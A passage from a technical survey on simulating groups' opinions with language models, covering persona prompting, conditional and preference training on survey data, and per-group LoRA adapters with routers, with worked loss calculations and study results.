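In an earlier study, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that the interview format helps. They reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and sorted them into nine types, which combine three ways of assigning the role ("You are...", "Think of..." or an interview) with three ways of signalling identity (a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", a list of categories, or a name such as "Ms. Hernandez"). They then had five models answer 100 OpinionQA questions as members of eight groups.

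With the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the group's real ones from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt gave the identity as a phrase or a list. It made no difference when the prompt gave a name. Interviews and names also led models to use fewer stereotyped words when describing themselves, but models given a name sometimes mistook surnames common among Black Americans for those of people living in France.

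The choice of model mattered more than the format. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers, which scored 0.25. In 88% of cases, Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on one answer. The two studies disagree about interviews, but they used different tasks and mostly different models, so both results may be right. A developer can't assume a format that worked for survey questions will work for rating comments.

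Newer commercial models are sensitive to wording too. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash six facts about each of 340 Americans and had them predict the person's answers to two questions about vaccines. One version of the prompt put party identification first and presented the profile as a formal survey record. On the question about trust in federal oversight of vaccine safety, this version raised all three models' agreement with individuals' real answers, though the gain for Gemini wasn't statistically reliable. In a follow-up test, the gains for GPT and Claude came mainly from listing the facts instead of writing them as sentences.

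The same changes had mixed effects on the overall percentages. On the oversight question, the formal prompt brought the distribution of answers closer to the real one for GPT and Gemini but moved it further away for Claude. On vaccine safety, giving income as a bracket instead of a dollar figure made GPT's distribution worse and Claude's better. When Huang and Lee reran the original prompt one to two months later, the fit on that question had improved for GPT and worsened for Claude. A developer who finds a good wording therefore has to recheck it for each model and from time to time.

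Differences between models were larger still. Only 4% of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude predicted 34% and GPT predicted none. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (Wigler and Tsfasman, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-ended answers from nine models. A simple classifier identified which model had produced a set of answers 88% of the time. When it had to identify which of five personas a single model had been given, it was right only 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Those personas were personality profiles, and demographic personas may affect the answers more.

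Some parts of a prompt matter less. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that rewording the instruction to answer in line with the persona had only a modest effect. It still makes sense to try several equivalent wordings before trusting a difference between two personas, and *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) offers a statistical test that accounts for variation between wordings.

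### Personas that are too typical

Even a well-worded persona tends to determine the answer too strongly. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The facts in the persona accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but in the models' answers they produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT. Asking again restored little of the missing variation among people with the same profile, as the models' answers varied between runs by only 12% of that amount.

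*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in models' answers as in people's. This is essentialising, or treating an identity label as if it determined what a person thinks. GPT-6.1-Sol, tested in October 2026, essentialised most strongly of the three models, so greater capability hasn't solved the problem. But it answered all the questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent.

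Developers often try to make personas less rigid by adding backstories, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or making its word choice more random. With the Qwen model, these remedies worked mainly by making each persona's answers less predictable. When asked the same question twice, the personas were only 33–59% as consistent as people questioned ten days apart. The study's method instead writes stable differences into each prompt, such as how closely the persona follows politics and on which issues it disagrees with its party. It then adjusts the answers to match published percentages for each party. On one survey, this brought the links between unrelated opinions close to human levels, while the personas remained 95% as consistent as people. Because the adjustment needs real percentages for every question, the full method doesn't work for questions nobody has polled.

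### Generating several views for each group

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to restore disagreement within groups without using any survey answers. Their method estimates how a country's population would answer a question:

1. It always divides people by age and gender. A model then decides which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for this question in this country.
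2. It forms every combination of these traits and estimates the size of each group by multiplying public population shares. It drops empty groups and those that a model judges implausible.
3. For each remaining group, a model writes a background for one typical member, followed by one to three short opinions that such a person might hold.
4. A model answers the survey question once for each opinion, and the method records the probability of each answer option.
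5. The method averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

Suppose there are $G$ groups and group $g$ has $k_g$ opinions, where opinion number $j$ gives option $o$ the probability $p_{g,j}(o)$. The group's average $q_g(o)$ and the final estimate $\hat{p}(o)$, with all groups weighted equally, are

$$q_g(o) = \frac{p_{g,1}(o) + \dots + p_{g,k_g}(o)}{k_g}, \qquad \hat{p}(o) = \frac{q_1(o) + \dots + q_G(o)}{G}$$

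In an example from Wu and colleagues, a question asks Belgians whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The model chose education and religion as the additional traits. For Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education, it wrote one opinion that Germany neglects smaller countries and another that Germany's influence is about right. For non-religious men of the same age and education, it wrote three opinions, one for each possible answer.

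The example also shows a serious fault in the filtering. The final list of Belgian groups includes working-age Muslims with less education but none with higher education. Multiplying population shares would have given the missing groups some weight, so the model must have removed them as implausible. Wu and colleagues warn that this filter can exclude real minorities.

The tests used four small open-weight models and 28,763 pairs of countries and questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. The health and environment questions were also tested separately. The error measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The method's error was 8–26% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities' text. The next table shows the results of removing parts of the method.

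| Version | Qwen3-14B, all questions | Qwen3-14B, health and environment | Mistral-7B, all questions | Mistral-7B, health and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.287 | 0.328 |
| Several opinions, no demographic groups | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.302 | 0.325 |
| One opinion per group | 0.396 | 0.327 | 0.306 | 0.275 |
| Same traits for every question | 0.289 | 0.350 | 0.289 | 0.348 |

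Restricting each group to one opinion hurt results the most on the full set of questions for all four models. On the health and environment questions, using every trait for every question hurt the most, except with Mistral-7B, for which one opinion per group worked best.

Variety seems to contribute more than demographic detail. With Qwen3-14B on all questions, one opinion per group was barely better than naming only the country, which scored 0.408. Several opinions with no groups did much better. Weighting groups by their estimated size usually did slightly worse than weighting them equally, although it should help if the model can predict each group's opinions. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger groups, which would explain the worse results. When they checked individual groups against survey records using Qwen2.5-7B, allowing several opinions reduced the average error from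 0.381 to 0.267. But more varied answers would reduce this error even if the model had learned little about the groups.

The extra accuracy requires many more model calls, with an average of 88 opinions for each question in each country. Keeping only the five opinions with the greatest weight still beat Modular Pluralism in most tests.

### When written instructions are enough

Persona prompting works before anyone has collected data, and a developer can correct a persona the same day someone objects to it. Anyone who audits the system can read exactly what the instructions say about conservatives or Germans, which they can't do with trained weights. But reading the instructions doesn't reveal how the model will use them. For example, "you are a woman" doesn't show whether the model will take offence when playing that persona.

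Suchecki and Florès consider such personas useful for exploring the likely direction of opinion, testing a questionnaire and comparing broad segments of a population. Their results don't support using personas to stand in for particular individuals or to study differences within a segment. Prompting should also work for representing a political party that has published its positions, because the developer can put the relevant text in the prompt and a reader can check the answer against it.

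Persona prompting is a poor way to measure how many people hold a view or to replace the judgment of minority annotators. If survey data exist, they can still improve the prompt. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using answers to the same or a similar question to decide which traits to include, and found no advantage in letting the model choose. Including every available trait is risky because irrelevant persona details cut performance on ordinary tasks by almost 30 percentage points in *Principled Personas* (2025).

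With enough data, a developer may not need a language model to predict survey answers. Huang and Lee fitted a standard statistical model to the same six facts about each respondent, and its predictions matched people's real answers better than the basic prompt's did in four of six comparisons. But training a language model on survey answers isn't always better than prompting it. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on real answer distributions, only Mistral-7B did better on new questions than it had with Demographic Pluralism.

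## Training one shared model that is told whose view to give

Persona prompting can only draw on what a model has already learned about a group. A developer who has a record of the group's answers can also train the model on them. In conditional training, the developer trains one set of weights on all the groups' answers together, and each example names the group that gave the answer. Users then choose a viewpoint by naming it in the prompt, as they do in persona prompting.

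### How the same weights learn different answers

Suppose a developer has the answers of Democrats and Republicans to several thousand poll questions. Training goes like this:

1. The developer turns each answer into an example that contains the party's name, the question and the answer, always in the same format.
2. The developer mixes the examples so that both parties appear throughout the training run. If all the Republican examples came last, the model would partly forget what it had learned about Democrats.
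3. The model reads a party's name and a question, and computes a probability for the answer that the person gave. The training software turns this probability into a penalty, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. After many such adjustments, the developer puts new questions to the model under each party's name and compares its answers with real ones.

On Pew's question about guns obtained legally, 76% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans see a connection with gun violence. The prompts for the two parties differ only in the party's name. Without that name, a model would do best by always predicting the average, about 58%. Including it lets the model lower its loss by learning a separate figure for each party. But the model learns to use the name only as far as doing so lowers the loss, and some trained models largely ignore it.

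To save computing power, developers often train one adapter for all the groups instead of changing the whole network. Because the groups share every trained weight, the model still needs to be given a group's name to produce that group's view, whereas a separate adapter for each group can work without the name.

### Three training objectives

The simplest objective is imitation. For a question $x$, a group $g$ and an answer $y$ from a member of that group, the loss is

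$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, g)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer. This is the penalty from the harbour-road example with the group's name added, and it grows as the model finds the answer less likely. For an answer of several sentences, the software adds up the losses for all the tokens. Nothing in the formula refers to the other groups, so a model can lower its loss for every party at once by learning bland sentences that any of them might have written.

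Preference training adds a comparison. Each example contains a preferred answer $y_w$ from the named group and a rejected answer $y_l$ from another group. One version, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), has the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x, g) + \lambda \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x, g)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x, g)}$$

The odds of an answer are the probability that the model gives it divided by the probability that it doesn't, and $\lambda$ weights the comparison term. If the model assigns both answers the same probability, $r$ is 1 and the comparison term is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the odds of the group's own answer are three times those of the other answer, the term falls to 0.29.

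Taking the rejected answer from another group trains the model to use the group's name. Suppose the data contain one conservative and one liberal answer to a question, and each is marked as better under its own group's name. A model that ignores the name has the same preference in both cases, so lowering its penalty on one pair raises it on the other, and the average can't fall below 0.69. However, such pairs also push groups apart where they agree, because the rejected answer can be one that the group's own members might have given. Zhao and colleagues instead built pairs within a single group, using as the rejected answer an option that fewer of its members had chosen. This teaches the model the group's most common stance but nothing directly about how the group differs from others.

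With multiple-choice surveys, a developer can skip individual answers and train on the group's percentages. The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a) \log \frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $a$, where $p_H(a)$ is the share of the group that gave answer $a$ and $p_\theta(a)$ is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the two match for every answer. Imitation has the same ideal solution if each answer appears in the training data as often as members of the group gave it.

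### A worked example

Suppose 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all", while the model predicts 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%.

| Answer | Group | Model | Contribution to the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 70% | 0.4 × log(0.4/0.7) = −0.224 |
| A fair amount | 30% | 20% | 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) = 0.122 |
| Not much | 20% | 5% | 0.2 × log(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 |
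| Not at all | 10% | 5% | 0.1 × log(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 |

The total is 0.244 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The term for "not much" alone is larger than the total, because the model assigns a 5% probability to an answer that a fifth of the group gave. KL divergence penalizes a model most for nearly ruling out an answer that people give. If the model assigned such an answer zero probability, the divergence would be infinite.

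The Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used for their alignment score, takes the order of the answers into account. It compares running totals of the shares, starting from the top of the scale. After one, two and three answers, the group's totals are 40%, 70% and 90%, and the model's are 70%, 90% and 95%. The gaps are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, which sum to 0.55, so respondents would have to move an average of 0.55 steps along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by the three steps between the ends of the scale gives a distance of 0.18, out of a maximum of 1.

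The two measures can rank two predictions differently. If the model predicted 70%, 5%, 20% and 5% instead, the KL divergence would rise from 0.244 to 0.383, because the model would greatly underestimate "a fair amount", which 30% of the group chose. The Wasserstein distance would fall from 0.55 to 0.40 steps, because most of the misplaced probability would be only one step from where it belongs. KL divergence ignores the order of the answers, so it would treat a confusion between "a great deal" and "not at all" like any other error.

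Researchers often train with KL divergence but test with Wasserstein distance. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained one model with each measure and got similar Wasserstein distances on held-out questions. They chose KL divergence because it also works for answers that have no natural order.

### Teaching a model the positions of Swiss parties

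Many candidates for the Swiss parliament explain their positions in writing on smartvote, a voting-advice tool. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) used about 100,000 of these comments, on roughly 200 questions from the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a Swiss policy adviser in a particular party, specified the reply language and asked for its opinion on an issue. The preferred answer is a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer is one by a candidate from another party on the same issue and in the same language, so the two differ mainly in politics.

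They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with ORPO. For comparison, they trained another copy by imitation alone and prompted several untrained models. They tested the models on 14 issues from the 2023 election that hadn't come up in the earlier surveys. The table gives each model's MAUVE score, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. Higher scores mean a closer resemblance.

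| Model | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, trained with ORPO | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, with example comments in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, trained by imitation | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, no examples | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.16 |
| Llama 3, untrained, no examples | 0.08 |

Without examples, the models gave nearly the same answer for every party. When asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, ChatGPT answered yes for both the Social Democrats and the right-wing Swiss People's Party, and recommended vouchers for poorer pupils both times. The ORPO model answered for the People's Party that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution, and for the centre-right FDP that schools are the responsibility of the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments. On average, its answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's did.

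A model can score well on MAUVE by sounding like a candidate, and candidates' comments are short and blunt, so a high score doesn't prove that the model's positions are right. Stammbach and colleagues therefore also had a Swiss political science graduate compare pairs of answers. The graduate preferred the ORPO model's answers in around 60% of cases. To check these judgments, the research team and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 of the comparisons at length. Their agreement with the graduate was moderate (0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is weak evidence because nearly all the ratings come from one person.

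The ORPO model also lost some nuance, winning 60% of the comparisons decided by accuracy but only 44% of those decided by nuance. Its entire answer on education for the Social Democrats was that equal opportunities are the foundation of the state, which sounds like the party but leaves out what the party would do.

The study doesn't establish that the cross-party pairs caused the gain from 0.38 to 0.64, because the imitation and ORPO runs used different training settings and no run took its rejected comments from within the same party. The team also tried two other preference methods but dropped them because the output looked unsatisfactory at first glance. Stammbach and colleagues suggest generating an answer for every party and having a stronger model summarise the answers in a balanced overview, though they leave open whether chatbots should give overviews, refuse political questions or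 openly take a side.

The prompted models in this comparison are long out of date, and the audit by Törnberg and Schimmel showed that newer ones respond to partisan cues. But a model can move toward a party without stating the party's position correctly, and the models trained on German and Swiss positions in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* still had trouble with neutral stances. The loss of nuance therefore doesn't seem to be limited to one small model.

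### When members of a group disagree

Preference training has a further problem with groups that are divided. Take the residents' association again, with 55 preference pairs in favour of closing the harbour road and 45 against. A widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the loss

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

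Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps $m$ to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable, and the rejected one less probable, than they were under $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Over all 100 pairs, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(m)$ is 0.55 for the answer in favour. If the model initially gave both answers equal probability, the ratio of their probabilities after training should be $(55/45)^{1/\beta}$. This is about 7.4 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. The model would favour closing the road 88% of the time, although only 55% of the members do.

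Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of distortion in *No Preference Left Behind*. They trained small models to discuss global issues as people in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa would, using preference pairs that matched each country's survey answers. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' opinions and each country's. For the United States, imitation lowered Pythia-2.8B's distance to 0.122, but DPO then raised it to 0.352. The other two countries showed the same pattern. During training, the model became steadily worse at preferring answers that matched minority opinions.

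Their remedy, group distributional preference optimization, splits an answer into an opinion and the text that expresses it. The model first produces a token for an opinion, such as "very bad job", and a KL term trains these tokens to appear in the group's real proportions. A DPO term then trains the model to prefer text that fits the opinion it has chosen. Preference pairs from members who disagree no longer conflict, because they belong to different opinions. The distance for the United States fell to 0.068.

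The method needs data in which each answer comes with an explicit opinion, such as a survey choice or a film rating. Yao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each country and left a version that handles several groups to future work. Adding the country's name to the prompt looks like an obvious next step, but they didn't test whether the model would then keep the countries' views distinct.

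### Learning from the answers of 22 groups

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a much larger dataset that uses only survey percentages. It contains 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups of Americans defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. The prompt is laid out like a questionnaire. For southerners, for example, it starts with a question about where the person lives, already answered "South", followed by the survey question. The model's probabilities for the answer letters are its predicted distribution, and training reduces the KL divergence between that and the group's real distribution.

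Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on OpinionQA, whose questions they had kept out of the training data. They also tested them on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. The table shows Wasserstein distances averaged over all questions and groups.

| Model and test | Prompted only | After training | Human floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, OpinionQA | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
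| Llama-3-70B, OpinionQA | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSS | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSS | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |

The human floor is the distance between the original sample and one redrawn from the same respondents, so no model can be expected to do better. A model that gave every answer the same probability would score 0.178 on OpinionQA, so Llama-2-7B was hardly better than a uniform guess before training. Training closed 47% of the gap between its starting score and the floor. The improvement was similar for all 22 groups, ranging from 38% to 54% of the gap. Suh and colleagues think this is because every group had the same number of training examples, no matter how few of its members Pew had interviewed.

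Suh and colleagues found that training works better when the data preserves disagreement within each group. When they trained Llama-2-7B to predict only each group's most common answer, the distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than prompting. When they copied each answer in proportion to its frequency, using 100 copies per question, the distance was 0.107. Training directly on the percentages gave 0.106. They argue that rounding alone can't explain the advantage of percentages over copies, but their figures don't support this, since the difference is only 0.001 and rounding to 100 copies can introduce an error of up to 0.005. The advantage of using percentages is that they require a hundredth as much data.

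Training on more questions helped, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the data produced 72–78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07. Pew would need a very long time to ask that many questions, and the error would still be more than twice the floor.

### Learning across groups and naming new ones

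The main advantage of sharing weights is that each group's examples can help the model represent the others. Much of what it has to learn is common to all groups, such as which answers almost nobody gives and how widely opinions usually vary, so a group with few respondents benefits from the data on everyone else. A user can also name a group that was not in the training data, which isn't possible if each group needs its own adapter.

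Suh and colleagues tested this on OpinionQA with 23 groups that were not in the training data. The trained Llama-2-7B closed 43.1% of the gap for them on average, almost as much as for the groups it had trained on. It closed 55% for people aged 18 to 29, although no training prompt had mentioned age. It did equally well for very conservative people, which is less surprising because the training data included conservatives.

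The weakest results were for people whose race was recorded as "Other" (27.5%) and for Orthodox Christians (29.8%). The label "Other" only excludes a person from the named groups, and the people it covers may have little in common. A new group name therefore works best when the model has already learned its meaning, or when it resembles names from the training data.

These percentages overstate how much the model has learned about the new groups. Any training that makes its answers more like those of Americans in general also brings them closer to those of 18-to-29-year-olds, even if the model has learned nothing about young people. To find out how much of the gain depends on the group, one has to change the group named in the prompt.

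### Testing whether the model uses the name

Conditional training fails mainly when the model gives almost the same answers whatever name is in the prompt. The loss often does little to discourage this. On the question about legally obtained guns, a model that ignores the name and predicts 58% for both parties has an average KL penalty of about 0.072 nats. On the question about guns obtained illegally, where the parties' figures are 88% and 84%, the penalty for ignoring the name is less than 0.002 nats. If most training questions are like the second one, the model can get close to its lowest possible loss without learning much about the parties.

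A swap test measures this directly. The tester compares the real answers of group $g$ with the model's answers under the right name, and then with its answers under another group's name $g'$. The benefit of the right name is

$$\mathrm{WD}\big(p_H(g),\, p_\theta(g')\big) - \mathrm{WD}\big(p_H(g),\, p_\theta(g)\big)$$

averaged over questions. Suppose one model predicts 58% for both parties on the legal-guns question, while another predicts 70% for Democrats and 45% for Republicans. Swapping the names changes nothing for the model that always predicts 58%, so its benefit is zero. For the other model, the error is 6 points for each party under the right name and 31 points under the wrong one, so the benefit is 25 points. With many groups, the tester can shuffle the names at random across the test prompts. A more expensive check is to train a second model on data with shuffled names. Any improvement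 it still shows must come from general lessons about how people answer surveys.

When Suh and colleagues swapped the group names in the prompts, the trained Llama-2-7B changed its answers to suit the named group. They compared six levels of education, only two of which had appeared in training. The model's answers matched real people's best when the prompt named their own level, and the match worsened as the named level moved further from it. Real groups also disagree more when their levels of education are further apart. The untrained model did not show this pattern. The trained model also passed this test for age and ideology, but it did not predict the "Other" racial group well.

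A model can also react too strongly to a group's name. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* proposes that naming a group should move the model's rating by as much as the group differs from the average of all annotators. Democrats are about 18 points above the average of the two parties on legal guns, so naming them should raise the model's answer by about 18 points. A swap test can look good even when the shift is twice that size, so it makes sense to report both the test result and the size of the shift.

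A model trained to match groups' answers in one survey may not match them in another. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with SubPOP's data and method, then tested it on four questions from the World Values Survey, with groups defined by country, age, sex and other traits. The differences between the model's answers for different groups already tended to be too small, and training reduced them further. The model's overall score for reproducing the groups fell in six of eight tests. Both improvements were on religious attendance, a subject that SubPOP's questions cover. da Silva and colleagues treat this as a test of transfer from American groups to international ones, and don't conclude that training on groups fails in general. Accuracy alone would hide the problem, because a baseline that gave every group the same average answer was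 at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 comparisons.

One-sided training data make a model much less responsive to group names. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on Pew questions using the answers of a single group. On political questions, a score for how well the model could be steered to a named group fell from 46% to 31%, and the model gave its trained group's position by default 93% of the time. The study then trained the same models to pick which of several answers fits a named group. This raised steerability to 66% but hardly changed the default answer. The models seem to have kept their ability to represent other groups, and practice in telling groups apart seems to have been enough to get them to use it again. Cross-party preference pairs provide similar practice, though nobody has shown that they work for the same reason.

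### From a few names to many groups

A list of 22 names covers few of the groups that users might ask for, and some groups have no name that a model would recognise. Spectrum Tuning identifies a group or person by a description, by examples of their answers, or by both. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models on long sequences, each containing a description followed by many answers from one source, often a single person:

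1. The software puts the answers in random order, so the model can't rely on their position.
2. The model predicts the first answer from the description alone. Since many answers are possible, it does best by spreading its probability over them in realistic proportions.
3. The model predicts each later answer from the description and all the answers before it, so it learns to adjust its guesses as evidence arrives.
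4. The loss counts only the answers, not the description or the questions.
5. In a fifth of the sequences, the software leaves out the description, and the model has to work out from the answers whom it is imitating.

The method would suit clusters of people who give similar answers but have no common label, because a few typical answers can replace a name. The data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, chat preferences and random draws of numbers.

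The tests used seven new datasets and three families of models. Compared with the original base models, the trained models matched the target distributions better in 10 of 21 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Ordinary post-trained versions did worse than the base models in 20 of the 21. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) for Gemma 3 12B was 0.077 with Spectrum Tuning, 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the ordinary post-trained version. The improvement was mostly in the probabilities assigned to answers. Gemma's top choice for an individual's answer to the World Values Survey was right 42.6% of the time with Spectrum Tuning, compared with 42.1% for the base model. Spectrum-Tuned models are worse chatbots than ordinary post-trained ones and often fail to follow instructions such as a word limit.

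*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) handles a larger number of named groups by changing what the model predicts. The model is given a question, a group and the national answer to that question, and predicts only how the group departs from the national answer. If it has learned nothing useful about the group, it returns the national figure, so it is easy to see whether the group's name adds anything to the prediction. The model was trained on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries.

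On 278 new questions, the model put an average of 4.5% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 5.6% for the national figure alone and 5.1% for a simple statistical model that adjusts the national figure by each group's usual difference from it. Training improved on both, but only slightly, mainly because most European groups answer much as their country does. Almost all of the questions came from survey series that the model had trained on. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has released neither the model nor the data, so other researchers can't reproduce the results.

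Imam also gave the same information to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which had no special training for the task. On 400 results from familiar opinion surveys, the specialised model correctly predicted whether a group was above or below the national figure 84% of the time. The Claude models were right 79–83% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions whose wording the specialised model had never seen, the Claude models were clearly more accurate, putting 3.3–3.7% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 4.7% for the specialised model. SubPOP's large gains over prompting were on models released between 2023 and 2024, so for a developer starting now, it would be worth checking first how much of that advantage is left.

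## Training a separate adapter for each group, compared with shared training

In a shared conditional model, every group's examples change the same weights, and only the group's name distinguishes the viewpoints. A developer can instead freeze the model and train a separate adapter on each group's examples. Training on liberals' examples, for instance, then doesn't change the weights used to answer as a conservative. But each adapter also can't learn anything useful from the other groups' data, so separate training may help or hurt.

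### How a low-rank adapter works

The usual kind is the low-rank adapter, from *LoRA* by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers $x$, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_0$ to produce its output $h$. Full fine-tuning can change every number in $W_0$. A low-rank adapter leaves $W_0$ alone and adds a correction:

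$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The developer sets $r$, called the rank, to a small number. $A$ condenses the $k$ numbers in $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a correction for each of the $d$ outputs. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially answers exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

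A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$, or about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many. However, the adapter's correction can depend on the input only through 16 numbers. This seems to be enough for many purposes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8, and Zhao and colleagues used 16 for each of their 13 American groups, training each adapter on a single GPU within a three-hour limit.

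### Storing and switching adapters

Adapters take up little space. In Hu and colleagues' work with GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter for some of the model's matrices took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model's weights. By their count, a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters would need about 354 gigabytes.

The software can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and use the sum as an ordinary matrix. The adapted model is then exactly as fast as the original, which suits a service that always represents one group. To switch groups, the software subtracts $BA$ and adds another group's product. It can also keep the adapters separate and apply the right one to each request. This is slightly slower, but it lets the software process requests for different groups at the same time, which suits a website that shows the German, American and Middle Eastern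 answers side by side.

The result can be called one model because all the groups use the same frozen weights, which hold the grammar and most of the factual knowledge. It is equally accurate to call it eleven models that share most of their weights, since each adapter changes what the model computes. The shared weights matter for leakage between viewpoints because, if the base model associates women with taking offence, every adapter starts from that association. Training removes it only where the group's examples contradict it. An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained on, so a developer who moves to a newer base model has to retrain every adapter.

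### Choosing which adapter to use

The simplest arrangement is to let the user choose which groups answer. Visitors to OpinionGPT pick a category (geography, politics, gender or age) and read an answer from every group in it. A developer can also fix the choice in advance. For example, a Turkish newspaper that uses a model to moderate comments could keep a Turkish adapter loaded.

If neither the user nor the developer chooses an adapter, a program called a router has to guess the right one from the text. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes CultureManager, a system with one adapter for each of several national cultures. Its router is the unadapted model, prompted to pick the culture on a list that is most relevant to the text. If the model answers "Others", all the adapters stay off. The router was right more than 95% of the time on most tasks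 and less often on spam, perhaps because spam reveals less about the culture it comes from.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained a small classifier to select adapters. It scores each adapter using the base model's internal representation of the request. If no score passes a threshold, the base model answers without an adapter.

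CultureManager's routing task was fairly easy, because many of its test texts were in the language of the culture they came from. A router for conservatives and liberals would have to infer a person's politics from how they phrase a question, which is harder and more intrusive. Users also sometimes want the view of a culture other than the one their text comes from. If a German student asks in German how Turks see a ban on headscarves, a router that relies on language will pick the German adapter.

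### What a wrong guess does

After a wrong guess, the model gives one group's view as if it were another's, and nothing in the answer has to reveal the mistake. Suppose the right adapter answers 70% of questions as the group would, and the wrong one 40%. If the router is right a share $\rho$ of the time, the overall accuracy is

$$0.70\rho + 0.40(1-\rho)$$

which is 68.5% for a router that is right 95% of the time and 61% for one that is right 70% of the time. If the model gets 60% right with no adapter at all, a router that is right less than two-thirds of the time makes the system worse than leaving every adapter off.

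Shen and colleagues used simulated tutoring to measure how much results worsen when a router is late to guess which adapter to use. One adapter explained things directly and the other taught by asking questions. Partway through each lesson, the simulated student changed its preference without announcing it, so the router could react only after the student's next reply. On average, 76.7% of the student's replies contained no objection, compared with 79.2% when the system knew about the change in advance. The loss was small because the students' complaints gave the router evidence of the change. That evidence may be missing with political viewpoints, since someone who asks for the Republican view on gun laws and gets the Democratic one may not know enough to object.

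### Learning adapters from feedback, and combining them

The personas in this tutoring study are ways of helping, not social groups. A second set covers tone (warm or impersonal) and length (concise or thorough). The training method could in principle work for groups too:

1. The adapted model answers a request.
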